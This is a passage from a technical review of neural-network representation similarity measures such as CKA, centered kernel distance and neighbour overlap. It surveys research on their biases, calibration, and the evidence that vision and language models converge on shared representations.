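The weak directions have mixed too thoroughly to recover, so inverting Q directly does not work. Recovering the strong directions is usually enough, since they dominate CKA. In simulations with two identical systems, the method inferred a similarity close to 1 from about 20 neurons, although the measured CKA was much lower.

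Missing neurons can even reverse a ranking of models. In one simulation with 200 inputs and 30 neurons, one model shared the brain's three strongest directions and another shared the next three. The second model had the higher true similarity, measured by CCA on the leading components, but the first scored higher on the sample because the sample preserved its directions better. Kang and colleagues also applied the correction to 20 of 103 neurons recorded in V2, an early visual area, and it raised the similarity of every model they tested. This does not show that the corrected values are right, because the true ones are unknown. The simulations are better evidence because their true values are known, but they assume that eigenvalues follow a power law, which real ones may not.

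Chun and colleagues' own correction needs no assumption about the eigenvalues. It extends the idea behind unbiased HSIC to neurons by also leaving out terms that pair a neuron with itself. They tested it on recordings from two monkeys with about 1,000 electrodes each, comparing two separate sets of electrodes in the same area of the same animal, where the true CKA should be 1. The corrected score was close to 1 even with few electrodes, while ordinary and debiased CKA were far too low.

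The corrected scores between the two monkeys were about 0.6 for V1, the first visual area in the cortex, 0.45 for the intermediate area V4, and 0.3 for the inferior temporal cortex. The artificial networks Chun and colleagues tested also matched V1 better than inferior temporal cortex, but relative to the similarity between the monkeys, they came about equally close to all three areas.

### The centered kernel distance

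Even with these corrections, a bias remains because CKA divides one estimate by others. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, prove that no method can remove it completely. In their counterexample, each neuron of one system belongs to one of two types, the first with probability p. Any estimate from a fixed number of neurons depends on p only through how many of them are of the first type, so its average is a polynomial in p. The true CKA is p/√(2p² − 2p + 1), which isn't a polynomial, so the average estimate can't equal it for every p.

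Xiong and colleagues therefore study a distance that uses the same ingredients without dividing:

CKD² = HSIC(K, K) + HSIC(L, L) − 2 HSIC(K, L)

Here K and L are the similarity matrices, each divided by its number of neurons. An unbiased estimate of CKD² exists, with the corrections for repeated inputs and repeated neurons. With ε = 1/n + 1/N_X + 1/N_Y, where N_X and N_Y are the numbers of recorded neurons, its variance is at most

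C (CKD² · ε + ε²)

The estimate is therefore more precise when the two systems are similar. The bound assumes that inputs and neurons are independent random draws, and that the average fourth power of a neuron's deviation from its mean stays below a single finite limit for all inputs. The rate does not depend on the dimension of the input space, so complex inputs such as natural photographs don't require exponentially more data. C depends on the size of the neurons' responses and contains a constant that Xiong and colleagues did not try to make small. The bound thus shows how fast the error shrinks, but they recommend resampling both inputs and neurons to get error bars.

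For a fixed number of measurements, ε is smaller when the numbers of inputs and neurons are similar. It is 0.0201 with 10,000 inputs and 100 neurons per system, but 0.003 with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons per system. The variance in trained networks and monkey recordings followed the predicted pattern. Xiong and colleagues advise keeping the two numbers about equal in experiments that sample neurons and use the unbiased estimate. Equal numbers are a bad choice for ordinary CKA between complete layers, because the chance level can then reach 0.5.

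CKD is not invariant to isotropic scaling, so doubling all activations in one of two identical layers makes the distance positive. CKD is therefore less suitable for comparing networks whose activations differ in overall size for unimportant reasons.

### How many inputs to use

For ordinary linear CKA between complete layers, 20 inputs per neuron in the wider layer keep the chance level below 0.05, and 100 per neuron keep it below 0.01. If the wider layer has 4,096 neurons, that means about 82,000 and 410,000 inputs. In language models, neighbouring tokens from one text are not independent, so each counts as less than one independent input. Layers with a low participation ratio need fewer inputs, and √(γ_X γ_Y)/(n−1) shows whether n inputs were enough.

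Debiased CKA needs far fewer inputs. About 1,000 are enough to tell whether two layers are related at all, unless the relation is very faint. Measuring how similar they are takes more, because the error for related layers shrinks only in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of inputs. The error is on the order of 0.03 with 1,000 inputs and 0.01 with 10,000, so 10,000 is a reasonable minimum for interpreting differences of a few hundredths. A quick way to check this error is to compute the score separately on two halves of the inputs and compare the results. Picking the best match among many pairs of layers raises the scores expected by chance again, so the threshold for a real match should be computed from shuffled data.

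If neurons are sampled too, the number sampled should be at least ten times the participation ratio. At ten times, debiased CKA is about 5% below its true value when neurons are sampled in one system and about 9% below when they are sampled in both.

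## Inputs and directions that dominate the score

More inputs make CKA more precise, but a few of them can still dominate the score. If one input's activation vector is ten times as long as the others in both networks, its dot product with itself is 100 times as large in each. CKA multiplies these two dot products together, so the result is 10,000 times as large. Directions with large variance dominate in a similar way.

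### Shifting part of the inputs

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, calculated what happens to linear CKA when some of the inputs move. Take a centered activation matrix X and choose a subset S that contains a share ρ of the n inputs. Make a copy of X in which the inputs in S stay in place and all the others move a distance c in one direction v. As c grows, the CKA between X and the copy tends to

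ρ/(1−ρ) × ‖m‖²/E‖x‖² × √γ

Here m is the mean activation vector of S, and E‖x‖² is the average squared length of all the activation vectors in X. The factor γ is the participation ratio of X, (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², its effective number of dimensions. The formula follows in four steps:

1. When c is very large, the shift outweighs every other difference in the copy. The copy then behaves like a layer with a single neuron z, which has one value for S and another for the rest. After centering and dividing by c, these values are −(1−ρ) and ρ.
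2. Linear CKA between X and this neuron is ‖zᵀX‖²/(‖XᵀX‖ ‖z‖²).
3. The rows of X add up to zero, so the rows outside S add up to −nρm. This gives zᵀX = −nρm. The squared length of z is nρ(1−ρ).
4. By the definition of γ, ‖XᵀX‖ = nE‖x‖²/√γ. Substituting these values gives the formula.

Suppose S contains only one input, an outlier. Because of centering, moving that input away from the others has the same effect as moving the others away from it. With 1,000 inputs, an outlier whose original vector had average length, and a participation ratio of 25, the limit is 1/999 × 1 × 5, or about 0.005, even though the other 999 inputs have exactly the same arrangement in both matrices. This is also the chance level for comparing X with an unrelated layer that has only one neuron.

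The middle factor determines how much a larger shift lowers CKA. In the four-input example, X separates inputs 1 and 2 from inputs 3 and 4 most strongly, and moving these two pairs further apart lowers CKA only to 0.97 in the limit. X separates inputs 1 and 3 from inputs 2 and 4 less strongly, and moving those pairs apart lowers CKA to 0.24 in the limit. If S is a random half of a large set of inputs, the mean of S is close to zero, and so is the limit of CKA.

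A later layer can be completely unaffected by such a shift. A neuron with incoming weights w receives (x + cv)·w = x·w + c(v·w), and the second term is zero if w is perpendicular to v. If the next layer is narrower than the current one, at least one direction v is perpendicular to the incoming weights of all its neurons. For example, if a classifier has ten outputs and a last hidden layer of 512 neurons, there are at least 502 independent directions like this. In a residual stream under RMSNorm, however, the shift would matter, because it lengthens the vectors and the normalisation would then shrink their other components.

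### Changing CKA while keeping the behaviour

Davari and colleagues first tried this on artificial data. They drew 10,000 points from a 1,000-dimensional cube and another 10,000 from a second cube next to it, then moved the second cube away in a random direction. The arrangement within each cube stayed the same, but linear CKA between the original and shifted data soon fell below 0.2, towards a limit of about 0.11 given by the formula. RBF CKA fell too, except when its bandwidth was 0.2 times the median distance, which made the score depend on close neighbours.

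They then took the activations of a convolutional network's last hidden layer for 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. They moved the activations of one class at a time, in a direction that crossed none of a linear classifier's boundaries between the classes. CKA fell towards 0, although the same classifier still sorted more than 90% of the images correctly. Moving a single image's activations also lowered CKA drastically, but only at much larger distances.

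In a third experiment, Davari and colleagues retrained a whole network to keep its outputs close to the original ones while moving the CKA scores between its layers toward a chosen target. The original network had an accuracy of 85.9%.

| Target | Accuracy, linear CKA | Accuracy, RBF CKA |
|---|---|---|
| First and last layers as similar as possible | 85.4% | 85.5% |
| All layers as similar as possible | 85.5% | 85.4% |
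| All layers as dissimilar as possible | 85.4% | 84.3% |

Networks could be trained so that their maps of CKA scores resembled a Christmas tree or a carrot, with accuracies between 85.3% and 85.7%. In the network trained to make all layers as similar as possible, a group of images from one class had moved far away from the rest. The training goals did not include such a shift, so the theorem's mechanism arose from the optimisation alone.

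The change in CKA was correct here, because the activations had changed. The experiments show that a map of CKA scores is poor evidence about a network's behaviour when the training procedure is unknown, as it often is for models downloaded from the internet. The experiments are weaker evidence against using CKA to compare networks that researchers train themselves in the same way. Davari and colleagues acknowledge that the shifts they constructed may never occur in many applications.

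### Blocks of similar layers in large networks

Ordinary training can also produce dominant inputs. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2020) used CKA to compare all pairs of layers within ResNets, convolutional networks in which groups of layers add their output to their input. In very wide or deep networks, a long run of layers scored as very similar to each other, forming a bright square in the map of scores that the paper calls the block structure. Narrower networks also developed it when trained on fewer images, so it depended on the network's size relative to the training set.

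The block appears because its layers share a dominant first principal component, which passes from layer to layer almost unchanged. CKA weights components by their variance, so when the first component carries nearly all the variance in both layers, CKA is close to ⟨u₁, v₁⟩², the squared cosine between the two first components. Removing this component before calculating CKA nearly erased the block.

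Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, then looked for the inputs responsible for this component. Most test images had small values along it, but a few had values orders of magnitude above the median and unusually long activation vectors. The images with these extreme values all had blue backgrounds for one ResNet-164, and white backgrounds for a second network with the same architecture but a different random initialization. A plain blue image activated the first network even more strongly than the photographs did, while a plain white image had much less effect on it.

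When Nguyen and colleagues left out the most dominant 10% of images, the block disappeared in all three training runs they examined. In one run, leaving out 1% was enough. They used the full test set and the unbiased HSIC estimator, so a small sample or a biased estimate can't explain the block.

Dominant inputs also explain why layers in a block look similar within one network but very different across networks trained from different random initializations. CKA approaches 1 when two layers share an extreme outlier, and 1/(n−1)² when each has a different one, which is about one in a million for 1,000 inputs. In both cases, the score depends little on how the layers represent the other inputs.

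The block is still partly a real property of the network. In the earlier study, Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the block's layers with little loss of accuracy, so those layers contributed little. But the dominant component seems unnecessary for good performance. When Nguyen and colleagues penalised any first component that explained more than 20% of a layer's variance, the block vanished and accuracy did not suffer. Randomly altering the colours of training images also weakened the block.

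These experiments used image networks that were large for their datasets, and Nguyen and colleagues leave open how far the findings apply to language models. Using an RBF kernel or cosine similarity weakened the blocks, but dominant images still affected the scores. A more direct check is to recalculate CKA without the inputs that have the longest activation vectors.

### Similarity inherited from the inputs

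Even without outliers, two networks may get a high similarity score because of the inputs they receive. Two photographs with nearly the same pixels will usually have similar activations in the first layer of any network, including an untrained one. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, demonstrated this by adding strong noise to all the weights of a ResNet trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to create two random networks. On 20 CIFAR-10 images, CKA between first layers was 0.99 for the two random networks, but only 0.95 for the original network and a version of it trained further on CIFAR-10.

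Their correction removes the part of each similarity matrix that the inputs predict:

1. Calculate the similarity matrix K₀ of the raw inputs, such as the pixel values.
2. For each network's similarity matrix K, find the multiple αK₀ that fits it best. This is a linear regression with α = ⟨K₀, K⟩/⟨K₀, K₀⟩, where the brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding up the products.
3. Subtract αK₀ from K. Set any negative eigenvalues of the result to zero and rescale it, because CKA needs a valid kernel.
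4. Calculate CKA between the two corrected matrices.

After correction, the related networks scored higher than the random ones, as expected (0.72 versus 0.43). Some of the 0.43 may be due to chance, because 20 inputs is a very small sample.

Cui and colleagues also tested whether each measure could distinguish 50 pairs of trained networks, with one network in each pair trained on ImageNet and the other on CIFAR-10, from pairs of random networks. In the fourth of eight blocks of layers, corrected CKA separated every trained pair from the random ones, while ordinary CKA separated none or 28%, depending on how the random networks were made. From the fifth block on, both measures failed almost completely. This may be because the trained networks differ there, or because deep layers depend on the inputs in ways that a linear regression can't remove.

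The correction can also remove agreement that matters. Suppose the raw inputs in the four-input example differ only in the stronger distinction of X, so that K₀ equals the similarity matrix of T. The correction then removes this distinction from every layer. G shares only this distinction with X, so its score drops from 0.69 to 0, while E's score rises from 0.86 to 1. If the networks' task is to report the stronger distinction, the corrected score leaves out the information they both use. Comparing the ordinary score with the score for untrained networks on the same inputs keeps this distinction and still shows how much agreement arises without learning.

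### Symmetric inputs

Inputs can also make equally useful representations look different. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) studies sets of inputs with a symmetry, such as the directions on a circle, where rotating every input gives the same set.

Their simplest network has four ReLU neurons, each most active for one direction, with the preferred directions 90 degrees apart. Suppose the inputs are the directions 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. If these are also the preferred directions, each input activates one neuron, and the dot products between different inputs are zero. If we turn the preferred directions by 45 degrees, each input activates two neurons equally, and neighbouring inputs have a dot product of 0.5. CKA between the two versions is 0.82 on these four inputs.

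Both versions represent directions on the circle equally well, and a suitably rotated readout can recover every direction from either. But no rotation of activation space turns one version into the other, because the ReLU cuts off different parts of the circle in each. Even measures that ignore rotations therefore detect the difference. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth prove more generally that performance stays the same on any task that respects the symmetry. Performance can differ on a task that treats some directions as special, such as recognising upright letters.

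The effect shrinks quickly with more neurons of the same kind. The dot product between suitably chosen inputs varies by 0.5 with four neurons but by only 0.025 with 16. But training can undo this. In some runs, 15 neurons lined up along four directions, and a penalty on activity left only four neurons active.

Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth also trained 1,000 networks to reconstruct rotated copies of a single handwritten character. CKA between two networks fell as the difference between their preferred directions grew (a correlation of −0.91), but the reconstruction error was unrelated to these directions. They say Cui and colleagues' correction can't remove this effect in general. CKA also changed as the images rotated in tests on standard image models, but these models' tasks probably aren't symmetric under rotation, so the change may reflect a real difference in function. It remains unclear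 how often the problem affects comparisons of large models.

### Categories that hide disagreement about single inputs

Researchers often compare image networks on photographs from many classes. *Dogs aren't Cars* (2026), a winning entry in a competition on comparing representations, argues that CKA then mostly measures whether the networks separate the same classes, and that whether they represent the differences between images within a class similarly has little effect on the score.

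Suppose two networks arrange the means of ten equally large classes identically but have nothing in common within the classes. For example, one might group dogs by colour and the other by size. In each network, half of the variance lies between classes, spread evenly over nine directions, and half lies within classes, spread evenly over 100 directions. With many inputs, the between-class directions contribute 0.5²/9 = 0.028 to the sum of squared variances, and the within-class directions contribute 0.5²/100 = 0.0025. CKA is then 0.028/(0.028 + 0.0025), or about 0.92, even though the networks have only half of their variance in common.

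In the competition entry, the lowest-capacity networks aligned most closely under CKA. *Dogs aren’t Cars* interprets this as forced agreement, because small networks can represent little beyond the categories their task requires. Kornblith and colleagues found that wider networks are more similar, which appears to conflict with this result, but they compared networks with the same architecture and different random starts, while the competition entry compared different models.

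When the entry restricted the images to dog breeds, disagreements between architectures became visible. Breeds are also categories, so this restriction removes only the difference between dogs and everything else. Subtracting each class's mean activation vector before calculating CKA would remove all category differences, but this requires knowing the classes.

### Simple features take up more variance

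Variance is a poor guide to how much a network uses a feature if training gives equally useful features very different amounts of variance. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, tested whether this happens by training networks to report several independent features of the same input. In their simplest experiment, the input was a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of one entry, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other entries was odd or even.

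In *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a network learned to report two features, one easy and one hard, perfectly on new inputs. Both features had the same role after the last hidden layer, where the network only had to read off a yes-or-no answer for each. Yet the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in that layer, and the hard one only about 5%. In a plot of the first two principal components, the inputs formed two clusters according to the easy feature, and the hard feature had no visible effect.

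To check that the network used both features, Lampinen and colleagues changed its activations directly. They calculated the difference between the activation patterns for inputs with and without a feature, then added or subtracted a multiple of that difference. This reversed the network's answer about that feature, and only extremely large changes affected its answer about the other one. Reversing the answer about the hard feature took a smaller change, as expected from that feature's smaller variance.

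Lampinen and colleagues found two causes for the imbalance. The first is learning order. The network learns the easy feature almost at once, and that feature's variance keeps growing long afterwards, especially while the network learns the hard one. Training the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. The second cause is that a network can compute a hard feature in several ways. For example, it can check whether exactly one of two statements is true by testing for "at least one, but not both" or for "the first only, or the second only". These methods produce different intermediate patterns, and part of the variance goes into those patterns instead of the final answer. The gap disappeared when the researchers trained the hard feature first and also counted the variance of all patterns in the four entries of its truth table.

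Features present in 10% of the training inputs also accounted for less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%. In transformers that gave their answers one after another, features reported earlier generally accounted for more variance near the output.

The bias sometimes favours the harder feature. Convolutional networks without residual connections represented an object's colour most strongly, but ResNets trained on the same task represented its shape most strongly, even though shape was the hardest feature to learn. Simple networks trained with the Adam optimiser and moderate dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, also slightly favoured the hard feature. Features that a network uses equally can therefore account for very different amounts of variance, and which feature accounts for more depends on the architecture and training.

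### What this does to comparisons

Lampinen and colleagues used RSA to compare networks trained on both an easy and a hard feature with networks trained on only one of them. The networks trained on both looked very similar to those trained on the easy feature and very different from those trained on the hard one. In another comparison, networks trained on the same hard features were less similar to each other than to networks trained on easy features of the same inputs, even though the easy-feature networks computed different functions.

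CKA exaggerates this imbalance because it squares the variances. Suppose a layer has only two directions, one for the easy feature with variance 50 and one for the hard feature with variance 5. Its CKA is 0.995 with a layer that represents only the easy feature and 0.10 with a layer that represents only the hard one. The corresponding Procrustes cosines are 0.95 and 0.30, so Procrustes reduces the imbalance but does not remove it. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt deleted principal components and likewise found that CKA can miss the loss of low-variance directions that a classifier needs.

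The same problem affects comparisons with brains. Researchers often treat the similarity between two animals or people as the highest score a model could reach, and attribute the remaining difference to noise. Lampinen and colleagues point out that some of this difference may come from features that both brains compute but represent in incompatible ways. A model could then match a brain as well as another brain does and still lack those features. It is not yet known whether brains have the same bias as artificial networks.

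### The case for weighting by variance

Kornblith and colleagues argue that variance weighting is justified because training favours high-variance directions and networks trained from different random starts share them. These directions would then deserve more weight as the most reproducible result of training.

Lampinen and colleagues' results partly support this argument. If features learned earlier take up more variance, CKA mainly compares what two networks learned first, which is useful for studying training. A low CKA score is then also informative, because it means the networks differ even in the features that usually dominate. But variance still doesn't measure importance, because the network in their experiment needed the hard feature just as much as the easy one to do its task.

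The block structure also limits the defence. In very large networks trained on small datasets, the first principal component depended on the random initialization, so the direction with the most variance was the least reproducible. Before relying on the defence, researchers can check whether the largest principal components of their own networks agree across training runs.

To compare two networks on a hard feature, a researcher can choose inputs that all have the same value of the easy feature. The easy feature then has no variance, so the hard feature accounts for a larger share of the remaining variance.

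## Shared neighbours, and whether large models converge

Neighbour overlap gives every input equal weight and uses distances only to decide which other inputs are closest. A single extreme input therefore has little effect on it, although such an input can determine a CKA score. Much of the evidence that large models are coming to represent the world in the same way is based on neighbour overlap.

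### Neighbour overlap

The calculation has three steps:

1. For each input, list the k inputs whose activation vectors are closest to its own in the first network.
2. Do the same in the second network.
3. Count the inputs that appear on both lists, divide by k, and average over all inputs.

Many papers call this score mutual k-nearest neighbours. The name is easy to confuse with mutual nearest neighbours, which *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes as pairs of points from two sets that are each among the other's nearest neighbours. Researchers usually divide each activation vector by its length before finding neighbours, so an input's neighbours are the inputs whose vectors point in the most similar directions.

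If two networks are unrelated, each input on the first list has a probability of k/(n−1) of also being on the second, because the second list contains k of the n−1 other inputs. This probability is the chance level, which is 0.0098 for k = 10 and n = 1,024. Unlike the chance level of CKA, it does not depend on the number of neurons.

In the four-input example, the scores against X are as follows, with ties between equally close neighbours broken at random:

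| Layer compared with X | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| R (rotated) | 1 | 1 |
| E (first neuron halved) | 0.5 | 1 |
| T (second neuron deleted) | 1 | 0.75 |
| G (shares the stronger distinction) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| H (shares the weaker distinction) | 0 | 0.5 |
| Chance level | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The choice of k can reverse a ranking. With k = 1, T gets a perfect score because every input keeps its nearest neighbour, even though T gives inputs 1 and 2 identical activations. E scores lower because each input has two equally close neighbours, only one of which is the nearest in X. With k = 2, E gets a perfect score and T is barely above chance.

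Neighbour overlap stays the same under any change that preserves each input's set of k nearest neighbours, even if their order or distances change. Suppose two networks both group photographs by subject, and each photograph has the same k nearest neighbours in both networks, all from its own group. One network could place the dogs next to the cats and the other could place them next to the trucks, and the score would still be 1.

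This tolerance also protects the score from outliers. Suppose k = 10 and one of 1,000 inputs moves far away. This changes at most that input's own list and one place on each of the lists that included it, of which there are about ten on average. Neighbour overlap therefore stays at about 0.998.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued in a position paper, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, that neural networks are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces". They expect this even of networks with different training objectives and data modalities, such as text or images. The name likens training data to the shadows in Plato's allegory of the cave, which are all that the prisoners see of real objects.

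Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence:

- **More tasks.** Fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few, so general-purpose models have fewer solutions to choose from.
- **Larger models.** If there is a best representation for a training objective, a larger model is more likely to come close to it.
- **Simplicity.** Deep networks tend to find simple ways to fit their data, and Huh and colleagues expect this tendency to grow with size.

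These reasons could explain why networks become similar to each other, but not why they would converge on a model of reality. For that, Huh and colleagues offer an argument about an idealised world:

1. The world is a sequence of separate events. Each event has exactly one picture and exactly one description, and no two events share either.
2. A contrastive learner is a network that learns to tell observations that occur close together in time from random pairs. With enough data, the dot product of its vectors for observations a and b approaches log[P(a, b)/(P(a)P(b))] plus a constant, where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together.
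3. Two pictures occur together exactly as often as the descriptions of the same two events, because both match the events one to one.
4. A network trained on pictures and a network trained on descriptions therefore arrive at the same dot products, up to a constant.

Centering removes the constant, so linear CKA between the two networks would be 1. The idealised argument therefore implies agreement on all pairwise similarities, which is a much stronger claim than agreement on neighbours.

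Real observations do not match events one to one. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that language may not convey what watching a total solar eclipse is like, and that a picture can hardly convey a belief in freedom of speech. They suggest that two models can agree only as far as their inputs contain the same information. The prediction held approximately in one small domain, colour. Arranging colours by how often they occur near each other in photographs gave roughly the same layout as language models did, and both layouts resembled human colour perception.

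### The vision-language experiment

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs of places, with k = 10. Models that solved more of 19 other image tasks were more similar to each other. However, 60 of the 78 were small networks trained on many different image collections, some synthetic. Their competence may have depended on their training images, so this result can't separate the effects of the two on similarity.

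The main experiment compared vision models with language models. The two kinds of model can't take the same input, so Huh and colleagues used 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. The vision model received the image and the language model received the caption, and each pair counted as one input. They averaged the language model's activations over all the tokens in each caption. They also capped unusually large activations, then calculated neighbour overlap with k = 10 for every pair of layers and reported the highest value.

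Language models that predicted text better shared more neighbours with the vision models, and the relation was roughly linear. Larger and better vision models also agreed more with the language models. CLIP models, which learn from images together with their captions, scored higher than the other vision models. More detailed captions also raised the scores, as expected from the argument about shared information.

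The highest score was only 0.16 out of a possible 1, meaning that on average about 1.6 of an input's ten nearest neighbours were the same in both models, compared with 0.1 by chance. The models are clearly related, but most of their neighbours differ. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is mostly noise or a sign of major differences.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" uses neighbour overlap because CKA had shown only a very weak trend, even between models of the same modality. It argues that CKA is too strict because CKA also counts exactly how dissimilar two unrelated things are, such as an orange and Bill Gates. This is reasonable, but choosing a measure after seeing the results makes an independent test more important.

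### Chance scores from shuffled pairs

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* points out that better language models are usually also wider and deeper, and that both can raise a similarity score by chance. Width alone can produce an upward trend in CKA. With 1,024 inputs and a vision layer of 1,024 independent neurons, the chance level rises from 0.50 to 0.67 as the language layer widens from 1,024 to 8,192 neurons.

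The paper's remedy, permutation calibration, works with any similarity measure:

1. Calculate the score s for the correctly paired inputs.
2. Shuffle the rows of one activation matrix, so that images no longer match their captions, and calculate the score again. Repeat this 200 times.
3. Sort all 201 scores, including s, and take the 191st from the bottom as the threshold τ. About 95% of the scores are at or below it.
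4. Report (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ.

Two unrelated networks then have at most a 5% chance of scoring above zero, and a perfect score remains 1. If two pairs of networks each have a CKA of 0.6, but τ is 0.5 for the first pair and 0.1 for the second, their calibrated scores are 0.20 and 0.56.

Deeper models tend to get higher scores by chance because researchers often report the best match among all pairs of layers. A vision model with 24 layers and a language model with 80 form 1,920 pairs, and the highest of 1,920 chance scores is usually higher than the highest of 100. Calibrating each pair separately would not solve this, because about 96 of the 1,920 would exceed their own 95% thresholds by chance.

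The solution is to repeat the search for the highest-scoring layer pair after each shuffle. Each round applies the same shuffle to every layer of one model and takes the highest score among all layer pairs as one chance score. The threshold comes from 200 of these chance scores. In a test on random numbers, the highest CKA rose as the number of layers grew from 2 to 128, while the calibrated score stayed stable.

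The search makes little difference for neighbour overlap. With k = 10 and 1,024 inputs, chance scores vary by only about 0.001 around their mean of 0.0098, unless a few inputs appear on unusually many neighbour lists. Even the highest of several thousand chance scores would be far below 0.16.

### The re-test

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* then repeated the vision-language experiment with 1,024 image-caption pairs and 204 model pairs. For each measure, it calculated how strongly the scores correlated with the language models' capability, before and after calibration.

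| Measure | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

SVCCA's apparent trend also disappeared. RBF CKA with a small bandwidth, which depends on the distances between close inputs, showed no alignment after calibration. The models thus increasingly matched in which inputs were neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours were. A comparison of language models with video models gave a similar result, although neighbour overlap increased clearly only for the two largest video models.

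The paper therefore proposes a weaker claim, the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods. The Platonic hypothesis implies this claim, because networks with the same distances also have the same neighbours, but the reverse does not hold. The name refers to Aristotle's interest in relations between things.

A correlation measures how regular a trend is, not how large, so a correlation of 0.85 is compatible with scores that never exceed 0.16. A weaker correlation of 0.45 doesn't prove that there is no trend. The paper cautions that similarity has no natural scale, so its results may or may not provide evidence for convergence, but they can't prove that models do or don't converge. The guarantee about chance scores also assumes that inputs are interchangeable, so the shuffling has to keep together inputs from the same source, such as frames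 from one video. It is still unknown why networks would agree on neighbours but not on larger distances.

### How local the neighbourhoods are

With 1,024 inputs, the ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1%. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue that this is too coarse to count as local. A small collection contains few images that are very similar, so two models may share neighbours because no closer images are available.

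They tested this by looking for neighbours of the original 1,024 inputs in much larger collections. They mainly compared DINOv2, a vision model trained without captions, with a 3-billion-parameter version of the language model OpenLLaMA.

| Neighbours counted | 1,024 candidates | 15 million candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.058 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.135 | 0.008 |

The scores in the last column are still above chance, but they are so low that the two models almost never share an input's closest neighbours. For a photograph of a car, the nearest neighbour in the vision model may be a car in the same pose, while the nearest in the language model is a caption about the same make of car. Pairs of models of the same modality still had overlaps between 0.35 and 0.62 in the large collections, so the harder test alone does not explain the drop.

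When Koepke and colleagues instead counted the nearest 1% of each collection, the overlap between vision and language stayed about the same whatever the collection's size. The trend with language-model capability also depended on how many neighbours they counted. Among one million candidates, it disappeared with 10 neighbours and returned with 10,000.

Koepke and colleagues conclude that the local agreement in the re-test is agreement on coarse categories. The results support this for comparisons between images and text. But CKA also depends mainly on coarse structure, and the results do not explain why most of its trend disappeared after calibration.

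The original trend may also be levelling off. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models, including recent ones that outperform the original study's strongest model on at least one benchmark. On tests of reasoning and knowledge, a line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' overlap with DINOv2 less accurately than the newer models' average did. On two benchmarks closer to ordinary text prediction, the trend partly continued. The vision models stayed the same, so these results do not rule out further convergence if both kinds of model improve.

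Short captions leave out much of what an image shows, which could explain the remaining gap. Koepke and colleagues wrote longer captions for ImageNet photographs with the help of a language model. Agreement rose but stopped improving at 100 to 250 words. At that point, CKA between vision and language models was 83 to 92% of its value between two vision models, while RSA was only 51 to 58% of its value.

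It is less clear where the disagreement lies. Koepke and colleagues attribute it to differences within categories. But when they calculated RSA separately within each category, the agreement between vision and language models was 77 to 85% of the agreement between vision models, a smaller gap than for RSA over all photographs.

The way inputs are paired can cause part of the drop in neighbour overlap. One image can have many correct captions, and one caption can fit many images. When Koepke and colleagues added more captions for each image, or more images for each caption, the overlap fell even though the models had not changed. They treat this as a limitation of the measure, not as evidence against convergence.

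### Translating embeddings without pairs

The evidence for detailed agreement is stronger among text models. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies text embeddings, the vectors that search systems use to represent whole passages. Its method, vec2vec, translates one model's embeddings into another's without seeing the same text embedded by both. It can find the right translation only if the two sets of vectors have a similar shape.

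Jha and colleagues took a million passages for one model and a different million for the other. They trained small networks to map both sets of embeddings into a shared space and from there into either model's own space, with four goals:

- Other networks, trained to detect translations, should be unable to tell translated embeddings from real ones.
- An embedding should survive a trip into the shared space and back.
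- It should also survive translation into the other model's space and back.
- The dot products between embeddings should stay about the same after translation.

They then translated embeddings of new passages and checked whether the correct target was the closest of 8,192 candidates. For models built on different base networks, it was the closest in 82 to 100% of cases with translation, and almost never without it. For models built on the same base network, the untranslated embeddings already found the right match at least 99% of the time, so those pairs provide little evidence about convergence.

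The method worked less well on data less like its training data. It was trained on questions and Wikipedia answers, and on medical records it found the right match in only 1 to 60% of cases for models with different base networks. For translations to and from CLIP, the range was 0 to 72%. Training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues kept the best of several runs. One translator did no better than guessing when its training settings weren't tuned. When trained with 10,000 embeddings from one of the models instead of a million, the same translator found only 1% of matches, but with 50,000 it found 81%.

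Finding one passage among thousands requires much finer agreement than the vision-language experiment showed. But Jha and colleagues claim such agreement only for networks with the same modality and training objective, a narrower claim than the Platonic hypothesis. Their claim fits the high overlap that Koepke and colleagues found between models of the same modality. The translators are nonlinear, so their success does not imply that the original embeddings have the same distances or would score highly on CKA.

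This agreement creates a security risk, because someone who steals a database of embeddings could translate them into a known model's embedding space and recover information about the texts. In a test on 50 company emails, Jha and colleagues recovered some information from up to 80% of them, as judged by a language model.

### Shared constraints, shared data or a shared world

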